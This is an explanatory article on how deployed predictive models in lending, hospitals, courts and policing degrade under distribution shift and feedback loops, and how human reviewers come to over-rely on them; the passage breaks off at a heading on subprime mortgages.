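# Distribution shift and over-reliance on deployed machine learning models in high-stakes decisions

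## How a model goes out of date and how people come to defer to it

A predictive model is a formula that turns an institution's records about a person into an estimate of something not yet known, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), or whether the police will rearrest a released defendant. Developers build the formula by machine learning, which means fitting it to past cases with known outcomes. The institution then applies it to new people. Sometimes the institution acts directly on the estimate, but in medicine and the courts a professional usually receives it as advice.

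*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Circumstances change while the model stays fixed, so predictions that were accurate at launch can become wrong well before anyone updates it. The usual safeguard is a professional who is supposed to catch errors in the output. This safeguard fails when the professional accepts wrong advice from the model, which is called *over-reliance*.

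### One loan model from training to retraining

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants for a two-year personal loan will default. It first has to define default. Lenders commonly use three months in arrears, though Hand, in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), points out that four months might be a more useful definition if the economy changed. The bank then gathers past applications, waits to see who defaulted, and fits the model.

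Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner replying to Hand in *Comment*, gives a timetable for how a credit-scoring model's data age. Loans go bad gradually, so the bank has to wait at least a year for a reasonable share of the defaults to appear. It needs more time to collect enough applications, cover seasonal swings in who applies, prepare the data, and build and install the model. The oldest data are commonly three years old when the bank starts using the model. Banks commonly use the model for another three years, and more than five is not unheard of. A model near the end of an ordinary working life can therefore rest partly on data from people who applied six years earlier.

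Before launch, developers test the model on cases they held back from training. If they picked those cases at random, the test is probably too easy. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) note in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that a random split gives the test cases the same distribution as the training cases, whereas the people the model is later used on may differ. A *back-test*, in which developers train the model on earlier records and score it on later ones, is closer to real use.

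Hand shows how a model can go out of date while a lender waits to see whether loans are repaid. The data covered 92,258 customers who took out 24-month unsecured loans from a major UK bank between 1993 and 1997, about 9% of whom turned out to be bad risks. Hand fitted two models to early customers: a linear one, which adds up weighted characteristics, and a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of splits and can pick up finer patterns. The tree did better at first, but its advantage began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank could not know how its first 5,000 loans had ended until two years after making the last of them, and by then it was considering roughly its 40,000th customer. The tree would therefore have begun to lose its advantage at about the time the bank could start using it. Gayler reports that credit scorers lean towards simple models because they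 expect the data to change.

Sources differ on how soon banks retrain a model, that is, fit it again on newer data. Hand writes that banks update their rules every few months, while Gayler's figures are in years. Neither gives a count, and they may partly mean different things by an update. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy US home loans from lenders, are at the slow end. They have relied on a score called Classic FICO since the late 1990s, according to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). The new mortgage scores that their regulator, FHFA, announced in *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) were the first in decades. Each applicant's score draws on a current credit file, so only the formula ages.

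Retraining does not bring the model fully up to date either. The bank's newest borrowers have not had time to default, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If it later loosens its lending policy, the model will score people unlike any whose repayment the bank has observed.

### How the data can change

X stands for a person's features and Y for the outcome. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts shifts by which distribution changes: P(X), the mix of cases; P(Y), the overall frequency of the outcome; or P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the features. The table shows the difference using an invented loan model with one feature, whether the applicant missed a payment on another debt in the past year. Each row describes 1,000 borrowers.

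| | Borrowers with a missed payment | Their default rate | Borrowers with a clean record | Their default rate | Total defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 150 | 40% | 850 | 4.7% | 100 |
| Covariate shift | 300 | 40% | 700 | 4.7% | 153 |
| Label shift | 200 | 60% | 800 | 10% | 200 |
| Concept shift | 150 | 8% | 850 | 10.4% | 100 |

In *covariate shift*, the mix of cases changes but the relationship between features and outcome stays the same. Perhaps the bank advertised to a new market, which Hand lists among the main reasons applicants change. Defaults rise by half, but the model's two probabilities, 40% and 4.7%, are still correct for the people who receive them, so covariate shift does not harm individual predictions in a model this small. A real model has many features, and a new mix can include kinds of applicants that were rare in the training data, for whom the model's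 predictions are little better than guesses.

*Label shift* means that the overall frequency of the outcome changes while the typical features of each outcome group stay the same. Here defaults double. As before, 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers have previously missed a payment, but the model's probabilities are now too low for everyone. The odds of default (defaults divided by repayments) have grown by a factor of 2.25 both for borrowers with a missed payment (from 60:90 to 120:80) and for the rest (from 40:810 to 80:720). The model can therefore be corrected simply by multiplying every borrower's odds by 2.25. This is a *recalibration*, which corrects the probabilities without changing how the model ranks cases.

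No such correction helps in the last row, which shows *concept shift*, a change in the link between the features and the outcome itself. Gayler observes that default depends partly on the economy and on how the lender later manages the account. Here, for example, the bank might have started helping borrowers who had missed a payment, while layoffs hit people with clean records. The model now ranks the groups the wrong way round, and the bank has to retrain it. The mix of applicants and the total number of defaults are the same as in training, so a bank that monitored only those two figures would miss the change.

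Groh (2022) argues in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* that most real changes involve features, outcomes and the link between them at once. A recession is one example. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) describes how rising unemployment adds to defaults and also changes what a borrower's income or job status implies about risk.

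A fourth, more mundane cause is a change in the data feed or in the way staff code what they see, even though the people being assessed may not have changed. If the bank's software starts to record a payment as missed after five days instead of thirty, the same borrowers will look riskier overnight. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives hospital examples. Diagnoses recorded under the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases do not match those under the tenth, and a routine update to a records system can quietly redefine a variable that a model depends on. Documented sepsis also rose measurably when hospitals were paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) notes that correcting the errors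 a new data standard introduced may sometimes be enough to restore performance.

### Ranking, probabilities and alerts

A model can fail on one measure and hold up on another, so the choice of measure matters. *Discrimination* is how well a model ranks high-risk cases above low-risk ones; the term does not refer here to unfair treatment. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The invented loan model has an AUC of 0.75 on its training data. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 40% will default.

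Suppose the economy improves and defaults fall from 100 to 50 in 1,000, while defaulters and repayers each look as they did before. The true risk is now 24% for a borrower with a missed payment and 2.3% for one with a clean record, but the model still gives 40% and 4.7%. The AUC is still 0.75 even though both probabilities are too high, because it depends only on how the features of defaulters compare with those of repayers. A bank that lends to its 800 safest applicants is unaffected, but one that rejects anybody above 30% will now turn away people whose true risk is 24%.

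*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) points out that a model of death from Covid-19 trained before vaccination would badly overestimate the risk afterwards. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. Their discrimination stayed stable but their calibration got worse, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC, which measures discrimination, would have missed the problem. The AUC can also change when a model's individual predictions are as good as ever, as in the covariate-shift row of the table, where it rises to 0.79.

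Many systems show users an alert but no probability. Their experience of the system depends on its *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are right. If the bank flags everyone with a missed payment, 60 of its 150 flags are correct, or 40%. After defaults halve, 30 of 125 are correct, or 24%, though the flag still catches 60% of defaulters. The share falls further as the outcome gets rarer. For example, if a sepsis alert catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, 47% of its alerts are right on a ward where 10% of patients have sepsis, but only 14% are right where 2% have it.

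### Waiting for the outcome

Calibration, the AUC and positive predictive value can't be calculated until outcomes are known. *Label delay* is the time between a prediction and when its outcome is known. It is about a month for a hospital model that predicts death within 30 days, and can be the full two years for the two-year loan. Courts wait about as long. Liu and colleagues describe the bail decision as a forecast of whether a defendant will violate the terms of release within two years, and a rearrest may come at any point during that time.

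The delay is also longer for good borrowers than for bad ones. A bank learns of a default when it happens, perhaps in month five, but can't call a borrower good until the term ends, so if it counted only settled cases early on, its failure rate would look far too high. Hand concludes that getting an unbiased sample requires waiting until the end of the term. Some outcomes can never be observed because the decision prevents them. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, and, in an example from Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021), a college can't observe how a student it rejected would have done there.

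### Accepting and rejecting advice

In the meantime, people have to decide what to do with the model's output. Liu and colleagues set out the possibilities in a grid, reproduced here with slightly different labels.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | Appropriate acceptance | Over-reliance |
| Person rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Older work often calls over-reliance *misuse*, as Parasuraman and Riley did in 1997, and under-reliance *disuse*. A high acceptance rate proves little, because someone who accepts 95% of a model's advice may be using good judgment or none, depending on which 5% they reject.

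*Automation bias* is the tendency to let automated output replace one's own checking. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the 1990s, defines two kinds of error that result. An *error of commission* is following a wrong instruction or warning without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence, as when a doctor treats for sepsis because the alert fired, although the chart points to a different diagnosis. An *error of omission* is failing to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. Omissions fit the grid only if silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong, and people do seem to take it that way.

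The research began in aviation, where computers were taking over navigation and fault detection. In *Automation Bias*, first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the phenomenon as recently documented and tested it in pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Skitka's report extended the work to process control, using a nuclear power scenario. Its first study gave 80 students a simple flight task and half of them an automated aid that was usually right. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. Students with the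 aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 compared with 84, and this advantage is a large part of why institutions adopt such aids despite the errors.

A related term is *complacency*, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, links it to having several tasks compete for a person's attention. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant when a model rarely errs, and then miss the few errors it does make.

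### Why the two problems compound

A reviewer whose habits stay the same will let more errors through as a model becomes less accurate. If she accepts 90% of the model's correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice, and the model is right in 90 cases out of 100, she accepts seven errors. If distribution shift then lowers the model's accuracy to 70 in 100, she accepts 21 errors, although she is no more careless than before. Her overall acceptance rate falls only from 88% to 84%, too small a change to concern a supervisor much.

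The loan officer could become more sceptical if she had evidence that the model was failing. The students in the flight simulator could have checked the aid against accurate instruments at any moment, but she has nothing comparable until the loans mature. Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for predictions that clash with their own judgment, and this may well expose a model that fails in some glaring way. But the method works only for people who still form their own judgment, and whose judgment has not gone out of date along with the model. Lu and Yin found that people with no information about a model's accuracy rely on it more when it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. A loan officer who learned what a safe borrower looks like in the same years the training data comes from will find that the model agrees with her, and probably will still find this after both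 are out of date.

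## What theory and simulation show

The loan officer learns nothing about outcomes until the loans mature, but the bank can read every new application on the day it arrives. Theory sets a hard limit on how well the applications alone can expose a failing model, so the two-year wait for outcomes still matters. Simulations also show that a model in use can alter the records its owners will later use to judge and retrain it.

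### Two futures with the same applications

If the invented loan model from the previous section predicts default for borrowers who have missed a payment and repayment for everyone else, it is right for 870 borrowers in 1,000 on the training data: the 60 defaulters who had missed a payment and the 810 repayers who had not.

In one possible future, nothing changes and the model stays 87% accurate. In another, the bank starts helping borrowers who have missed a payment, while some borrowers with clean records lose their jobs, as in the table's concept-shift row. Only 12 of the 150 flagged borrowers now default, along with 88 of the other 850, so the model is right about 774 of the 1,000, or 77.4%. The applications are identical in both futures. Any method that uses only the applications, however many there are, must therefore give the same accuracy estimate for both, and that estimate will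 be wrong for at least one.

Even when the applications do change, the bank can't tell from them what the change means. Suppose the number of applicants with a missed payment rises from 150 to 200 in 1,000. The bank may have attracted a different clientele whose risks are as before (covariate shift), and then about 38 of the 800 people with clean records will default. Or the overall default rate may have doubled (label shift), and then 80 of them will. The model's overall accuracy happens to be almost the same in the two cases, at 84.2% and 84.0%, but a bank that lends to those 800 people will have about twice as many bad loans in the second.

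*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that measuring an old model's accuracy on new data without outcomes is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible new model. Someone with complete knowledge of the training distribution and the new inputs can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave one possible P(Y|X), the link between features and outcome. Anyone who knew the new P(Y|X) could use it to make the best possible predictions.

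### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

Methods that estimate accuracy early have to rely on an assumption. If the bank assumes covariate shift, it can reweight its old cases to match the new mix. Each old borrower with a missed payment counts for 200/150, or 1.33, and each borrower with a clean record for 800/850, or 0.94. The accuracy on the reweighted cases is 84.2%, which is correct if the assumption holds. The old data must also include every kind of new applicant, because reweighting can't make up for a group with no past cases.

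If the bank assumes label shift, it can calculate the new default rate from the applications. In training, 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers had missed a payment. If those figures still hold, a default rate of q produces a missed-payment share of 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q). The bank observes a share of 0.20, so q must be 0.20, and it can multiply everyone's odds by 2.25 as before. But if the change was a covariate shift, this correction raises the estimate for borrowers with a missed payment from the correct 40% to 60%.

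With many features, the bank can't solve a single equation by hand, and estimators usually work from the model's own probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) is a recent example. Its method assumes no concept shift and depends on a model whose probabilities are accurate to begin with. The bank would have trouble checking for concept shift without the outcomes it is waiting for.

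Another approach estimates accuracy on new cases from the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues take held-out cases with known outcomes and set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model was right on 87% of these cases, 87% of them lie above the threshold. If only 80% of new cases lie above the same threshold, they estimate that accuracy has fallen to 80%. On a range of image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those from earlier methods.

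Those benchmarks included blurred or corrupted images and unfamiliar subgroups, where a model often becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate. But in the concept-shift future, the applications are the same as before, so the model's confidence doesn't change, and the method would still report 87% when the true figure is 77.4%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method must fail on some shifts. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which proposes a newer confidence-based tool called MOVAL, recommends a small sample of new cases with known outcomes when the shift may be severe. It also recommends manual review if estimated performance drops below what the application requires. The sample is practical where an expert can supply the right answer today, as when a radiologist reads a scan, but a bank has to wait two years for a two-year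 repayment record.

### When predictions change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies distribution shift that the model itself helps cause, unlike the shifts discussed so far. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome. In the paper's opening example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely still. If the bank doesn't notice this effect, it sees what looks like ordinary distribution shift, and the usual response is to retrain the model on newer data. Retraining changes the predictions, which changes the outcomes again, so the process may never settle.

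Perdomo and colleagues work through a small case with a biased coin, which carries over to lending with invented numbers. Half of a bank's borrowers are risky and half are safe. If the bank charged everyone the same, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would default. The model has a single parameter, θ, and predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for risky borrowers and 0.5 − θ for safe ones. Interest rates follow the predictions, so the actual rate among risky borrowers is 0.7 + 0.25θ. The 0.25 measures how strongly predictions affect outcomes. Each retraining sets the prediction to the default rate the bank has just observed, which gives

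new θ = 0.2 + 0.25 × old θ.

Starting from a model that treats everyone alike (θ = 0), the risky group fares as follows.

| Round | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 76.25% |
| 4 | 76.25% | 76.56% |

Each change is a quarter of the one before, and the predictions settle at 76.67%, which equals the actual rate. Retraining then returns the same model, which Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively stable*.

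Their general condition for settling is ε < γ/β. Here ε is the furthest that the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. It sets how sharply the error must rise as the parameters move away from their best values. β caps how fast the loss function's slope can change as the parameters or the data change. When the condition holds, each retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. In the loan example γ and β are equal and ε is 0.25, which explains the quartering. Retraining therefore settles if people's outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions and the loss function is curved and smooth enough.

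When the response to predictions is strong, retraining can cycle instead of settling on a stable model. Suppose a hospital treats every patient if its model puts the risk of a complication at 50% or more, and treats nobody otherwise. Suppose also that the treatment always works and that untreated patients always develop the complication. If the model predicts a high risk, the hospital treats everyone, no complications occur, and the retrained model predicts 0%. The hospital then stops treating, every patient develops the complication, and the next model predicts 100%. Perdomo and colleagues give the mathematical version of this case, in which the model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

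They also simulated a credit scorer with 18,357 real borrower records. Applicants could adjust three of ten features, including their number of open credit lines, to look safer, but doing so did not change whether they would repay. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted little and did not settle when they adjusted a lot. The researchers set the strength of this response themselves rather than estimating it from how real applicants behave.

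A stable model is not necessarily a good one. In the loan example, the stable model has an average squared error of 0.179. A model that predicted a 90% chance of default for risky borrowers would have an error of only 0.170, even though 80% of them would default. Exaggerating the risk drives more of them into default, which makes the group easier to predict. Among safe borrowers, the model does the reverse. Few people would want a lender to reduce its error this way. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can also be far worse than the best available one, and constructs a case in which retraining converges on the model with the highest error.

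Accuracy figures may not reveal that a deployed model is causing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that keep their performance after deployment but make people worse off. For example, if doctors withheld a useful treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients would do badly and the model would appear highly accurate. The paper also finds that a fall in discrimination after deployment can be a sign of benefit, because the model is marked wrong when it correctly flags a patient and doctors then save them.

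### Simulated feedback in policing

Policing is especially prone to feedback loops because patrols produce some of the data that directs later patrols. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. PredPol is a US company whose software forecasts where crime will occur, using an algorithm that comes from earthquake research. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for its location, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the effect fades with time.

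Two clusters of largely non-white, poor neighbourhoods in Oakland had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Yet estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm reproduced the pattern in the police records, and would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers sent to a targeted location would record 20% more crime there, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm for each day of 2011. The gap between its forecasts for targeted and untargeted areas became wider than in a run without the extra crimes.

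Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live, and that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum correctly added that the feedback loop would appear even if the drug-use estimates were wrong, but the loop does depend on the assumed extra 20%.

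*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing as drawing balls from an urn. A single officer covers areas A and B, each represented by a colour. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and visits the area that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour. The urn represents the police records, so a crime in the area the officer did not visit adds no ball.

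If both areas have the same crime rate, the records settle at a random proportion instead of the even split they should show. The distribution of that proportion depends on the starting balls, and with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If the rates differ, all patrols go to the area with the higher rate in the limit. For example, if an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, then from an even start B supplies 52.4% of new records, which is its fair share. But as B's share of all records approaches 52.4%, the officer visits B more often, and B's share of new records rises towards 54.8% and continues to grow.

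However, the model can take a very long time to approach this limit. The records for A grow roughly as the 10/11 power of the records for B. Starting from equal and fairly large numbers, B's records must multiply by 9 to the power of 11, about 31 billion, before B reaches 90% of the total. A department would have replaced its software long before then. The 10%-against-11% example proves that the procedure cannot learn the true rates, but is poor evidence of how fast a small difference in rates would produce a large imbalance in the records.

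Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more between areas and when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Lum and Isaac's data for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. The urn started with 609 balls for one area and 379 for the other, and the estimated crime rates were 3.69 and 2.82 a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed after every round, to imitate PredPol's use of data from a limited period. Patrols in proportion to crime would have gone to the area with more crime 56.7% of the time. Over 1,000 simulated days, the probability of sending patrols there moved towards 100%.

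That outcome requires police to learn of crime only by finding it themselves, but residents also report crimes, including in places without patrols. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crime equal weight, the urn still settled on the wrong split. The error was small, though. With the Oakland rates, their formula puts about 60% of patrols in the busier area, slightly above the correct 56.7%. This result rests on the generous assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. They also ran PredPol's algorithm, and its forecasts varied wildly from run to run. It seemed to remain prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes in the data.

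Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes more often in places that officers visit more often. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the department ignores 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the correct proportions. They warn that it might fail if the police find or hear about crime at rates that do not reflect the true crime rates.

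In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) tested whether a feedback loop could arise from data with no pattern. They scattered crimes at random over a grid of 40 by 40 cells. They assumed that police normally record 30% of crimes, based on a comparison of police figures with a national crime survey, and record a larger share wherever the algorithm sends them. The algorithm sent patrols to cells that had a few extra crimes by chance, and those patrols then recorded still more crime there. Within ten simulated days the cells had begun to separate into heavily and lightly policed groups, although crime remained equally likely everywhere.

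Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create biased loops on its own, but their control run suggests a narrower reading. When they removed the effect of patrols on recording, the algorithm usually identified random crime as random, so the loop needed both the algorithm and the extra recording. The loop also disappeared when they raised the normal recording rate and lowered the rate that patrols could achieve. The amount of crime matters too. One setting that produced a loop had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every cell. With much lower numbers, modelled on police data for the English county of Kent, the loop was weaker and the results were inconclusive, though the forecasts had little to do with where crime occurred.

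None of these simulations allows patrols to deter crime. If patrols deter more crime than they uncover, recorded crime in a heavily patrolled area will fall and the algorithm will start sending officers elsewhere. Perdomo and colleagues mention deterrence as one way crime forecasts change their own future data. PredPol's developers reject the claim that patrols inflate the crime figures, so the dispute is largely about which effect is stronger, and simulations that leave out deterrence can't settle it.

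### Simulated feedback in hospitals

Successful treatment can make hospital records misleading as training data. If a model flags a patient as likely to die, and doctors intervene and the patient lives, the records link a dangerous set of test results to survival. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this a *label inversion* and simulate its effects using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They assumed that acting on a correct warning prevents the outcome in a fixed share of cases, from 5% to 75%. They changed the recorded outcomes to match and trained new models on the altered records.

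Their first scenario repeatedly retrains a model that predicts death in intensive care. They set each version to catch 90% of deaths and measured its *specificity*, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. When only 5% of correct warnings saved a life, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, which means the model flagged 73% of survivors instead of 56%. The AUC, which measures discrimination, fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect if they had learned from patients who showed danger signs but were then rescued.

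In the second scenario, a hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury and later trains a separate model to predict death. Preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death that would have followed from it. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so a hospital monitoring only AUC might not have been alarmed.

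In the third scenario, both models run at once. A doctor who acts on one prediction changes the patient's condition, so the other prediction is out of date before anyone reads it. This hardly mattered when doctors acted on 10% of correct warnings. When they acted on 75%, about 5,800 of the 23,053 kidney predictions and 7,000 of the 23,053 death predictions were no longer valid.

The journal version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining in the first scenario and by 8% to 15% in the second. In the third, each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

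The small share of successful interventions in the first scenario did surprisingly large damage, and prevention may not be the only cause. The main runs also assumed that 1% of patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk were neglected as a result and died. These patients look healthy in their records, so a model required to catch 90% of all deaths must lower its threshold to include them, which also flags many more survivors. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining makes the model worse even without neglect, but their headline figures combine the two effects.

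They tried giving the new model data on which patients had received an intervention, and they separately tried leaving those patients out of the training data. Both repairs require the hospital to record when a clinician acts on a prediction, and neither fully restored performance. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a summary from the American College of Physicians, reports the researchers' advice that developers simulate their update plan at each hospital that will use the model.

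The same problem can arise outside medicine, as Vaid argues in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* A bank may help borrowers who miss a payment, so that they go on to repay in full. If it retrains its model on their records without noting who received help, the new model will rate such borrowers as safe. The bank may then withdraw the help that enabled them to repay.

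This problem has come up in practice with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. General practitioners could already see version 3 while version 4 was being developed, and *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that doctors might have intervened because of the earlier scores. The data for version 4 could therefore already reflect the effects of version 3.

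### The arithmetic of a human check

In the hospital simulations, the damage grew as clinicians followed more of the advice. Deference also determines how many of a model's errors get through on the day. For yes-or-no decisions, a short formula gives the accuracy of a person and a model working together:

team accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)(1 − w)

Here *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and *w* is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The team is right when the person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Rejecting wrong advice is enough because there are only two possible answers.

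Suppose a reviewer accepts a share c = 95% of a model's correct advice and a share w = 70% of its wrong advice. If the model is 90% accurate, the team is right 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5% of the time. If distribution shift lowers the model's accuracy to 75%, the team's accuracy falls to 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 78.75%. The team loses 9.75 points when the model loses 15, so the reviewer offsets about a third of the model's loss. In general, the team loses c + w − 1 points for every point the model loses, or 0.65 points in this example.

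At launch, this team is slightly less accurate than the model alone because the reviewer overrules correct advice more often than incorrect advice. She improves on the model only when its accuracy drops below six in seven, or about 86%. An institution that evaluated her while the model was new might reasonably conclude that she added nothing, and remove her shortly before the model's accuracy fell far enough for her to help.

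To keep the team's accuracy at 88.5% after the shift, the reviewer would have to reject 69% of wrong advice instead of 30%, while still accepting 95% of right advice. She would probably have no outcomes from which to learn that errors had become more common.

The formula assumes that c and w stay the same as the model gets worse, but they may change. If the shift brings in very unusual cases, the new errors may be easy to spot, which would lower w. If the reviewer's knowledge has gone out of date in the same way as the model, w will rise. With w at 0.90 and the model at 75%, the team is right 73.75% of the time, less often than the model alone. The formula also counts all errors equally, whereas a missed case of sepsis usually matters more than a false alarm. Realistic values for c and w have to come from experiments with people.

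### From simulated to real deployments

The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, notes that the 2016 Oakland study did not use actual PredPol predictions. Lum and Isaac ran the company's published algorithm themselves, on a type of crime they chose because health surveys provided data for comparison. Their results therefore don't show whether Oakland, or any other city, sent officers to the wrong places because of a forecast.

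These studies also rest on assumptions about how people respond to a model's output. In the simulation by Chapman and colleagues, police follow every recommendation. Real officers might ignore the forecasts, or might already have been patrolling the same streets, and in either case the software would add little to the feedback loop. The hospital researchers varied how often doctors acted on warnings and how often their actions worked, but they acknowledge that neither figure is usually known in advance, which is partly why their estimates range so widely.

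Real institutions also interrupt the process by switching models off, changing suppliers and correcting their records, whereas simulations usually keep retraining the model on schedule until the end. To find out whether a loop is operating in a particular city or hospital, researchers need to know what the model recommended, whether anyone acted on it, and what would have happened otherwise. Institutions can log the recommendations and actions, though many do not. No log can record what would have happened otherwise, so researchers have to estimate it from similar places or people where the model was not in use.

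## Back-tests: models trained on the past and scored on later records

A back-test uses changes that have already happened, so researchers don't have to assume how conditions will change, as they would in a simulation. They also don't have to wait for outcomes, because these are already recorded.

### Why random splits hide ageing

Suppose a hospital has records from 2010 to 2019 and holds back a random fifth of its patients for testing. A model tested on a patient from 2015 has then been trained on other patients from 2015 and on later patients from 2016 to 2019. If the hospital changed its laboratory codes in 2015, the training data includes both versions. A deployed model never has this advantage, because all its patients arrive after its training data ends.

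Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, tested how models trained on past medical records perform on later ones. They used six sources of records, covering cancer, Covid-19, intensive care, liver transplants and chest X-rays. For each year (each month for Covid-19), they trained a model on the data up to that point and scored it on held-out patients from the same year and on all patients from every later year. The AUC from a random split, which ignores dates, was mostly higher than the AUC of any model a hospital could have deployed at the time. Random splits are still common in research. None of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health took time into account, perhaps partly because publishers of medical data often remove dates to protect patients' privacy.

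How quickly the models' performance declined depended on the data. Their AUCs stayed fairly stable in the intensive-care, transplant and X-ray records, although the intensive-care and X-ray records give only a three-year range for each date, which may have blurred sudden changes. The sharpest drops came in a US cancer registry, where the task was to predict whether a patient would survive for five years. In 1988 the registry adopted a new set of codes for the extent of a tumour, which it dropped after 2003. The AUC of newly trained models jumped when the registry adopted the codes, and several of those models lost accuracy abruptly when it dropped them. For lung cancer, models trained on the whole history avoided a drop that occurred in models trained on only the latest four years, probably because they had learned from the older records to predict without the codes.

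Models trained on all the history were more reliable as they aged in every dataset except the national Covid-19 records. In that dataset, models trained on only the latest four months did better, no matter how long ago they had been trained. The pandemic was changing fast, and four months still provided plenty of data because the records covered 941,140 patients and had few features.

More complex models often lost their advantage over simpler ones as they aged. Boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) and neural networks beat logistic regression, a simple linear method, on fresh data for colon cancer, lung cancer and national Covid-19 cases, but fell behind it after about four years for the two cancers and seven months for Covid-19. Hand's decision tree for UK loans also lost its advantage over time. But boosted trees stayed ahead throughout for breast cancer and liver transplant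 candidates, so a developer can't assume that the simpler model will eventually perform better.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure calibration or account for label delay, the wait before an outcome is known. A patient diagnosed in 1990 could be in the training data of a model launched in 1990, though nobody knew until 1995 whether she would survive for five years. A strict back-test would leave a gap as long as that wait between the end of the training data and the launch, so the cancer models' newest training data would have been five years old at launch.

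### Subprime mortgages

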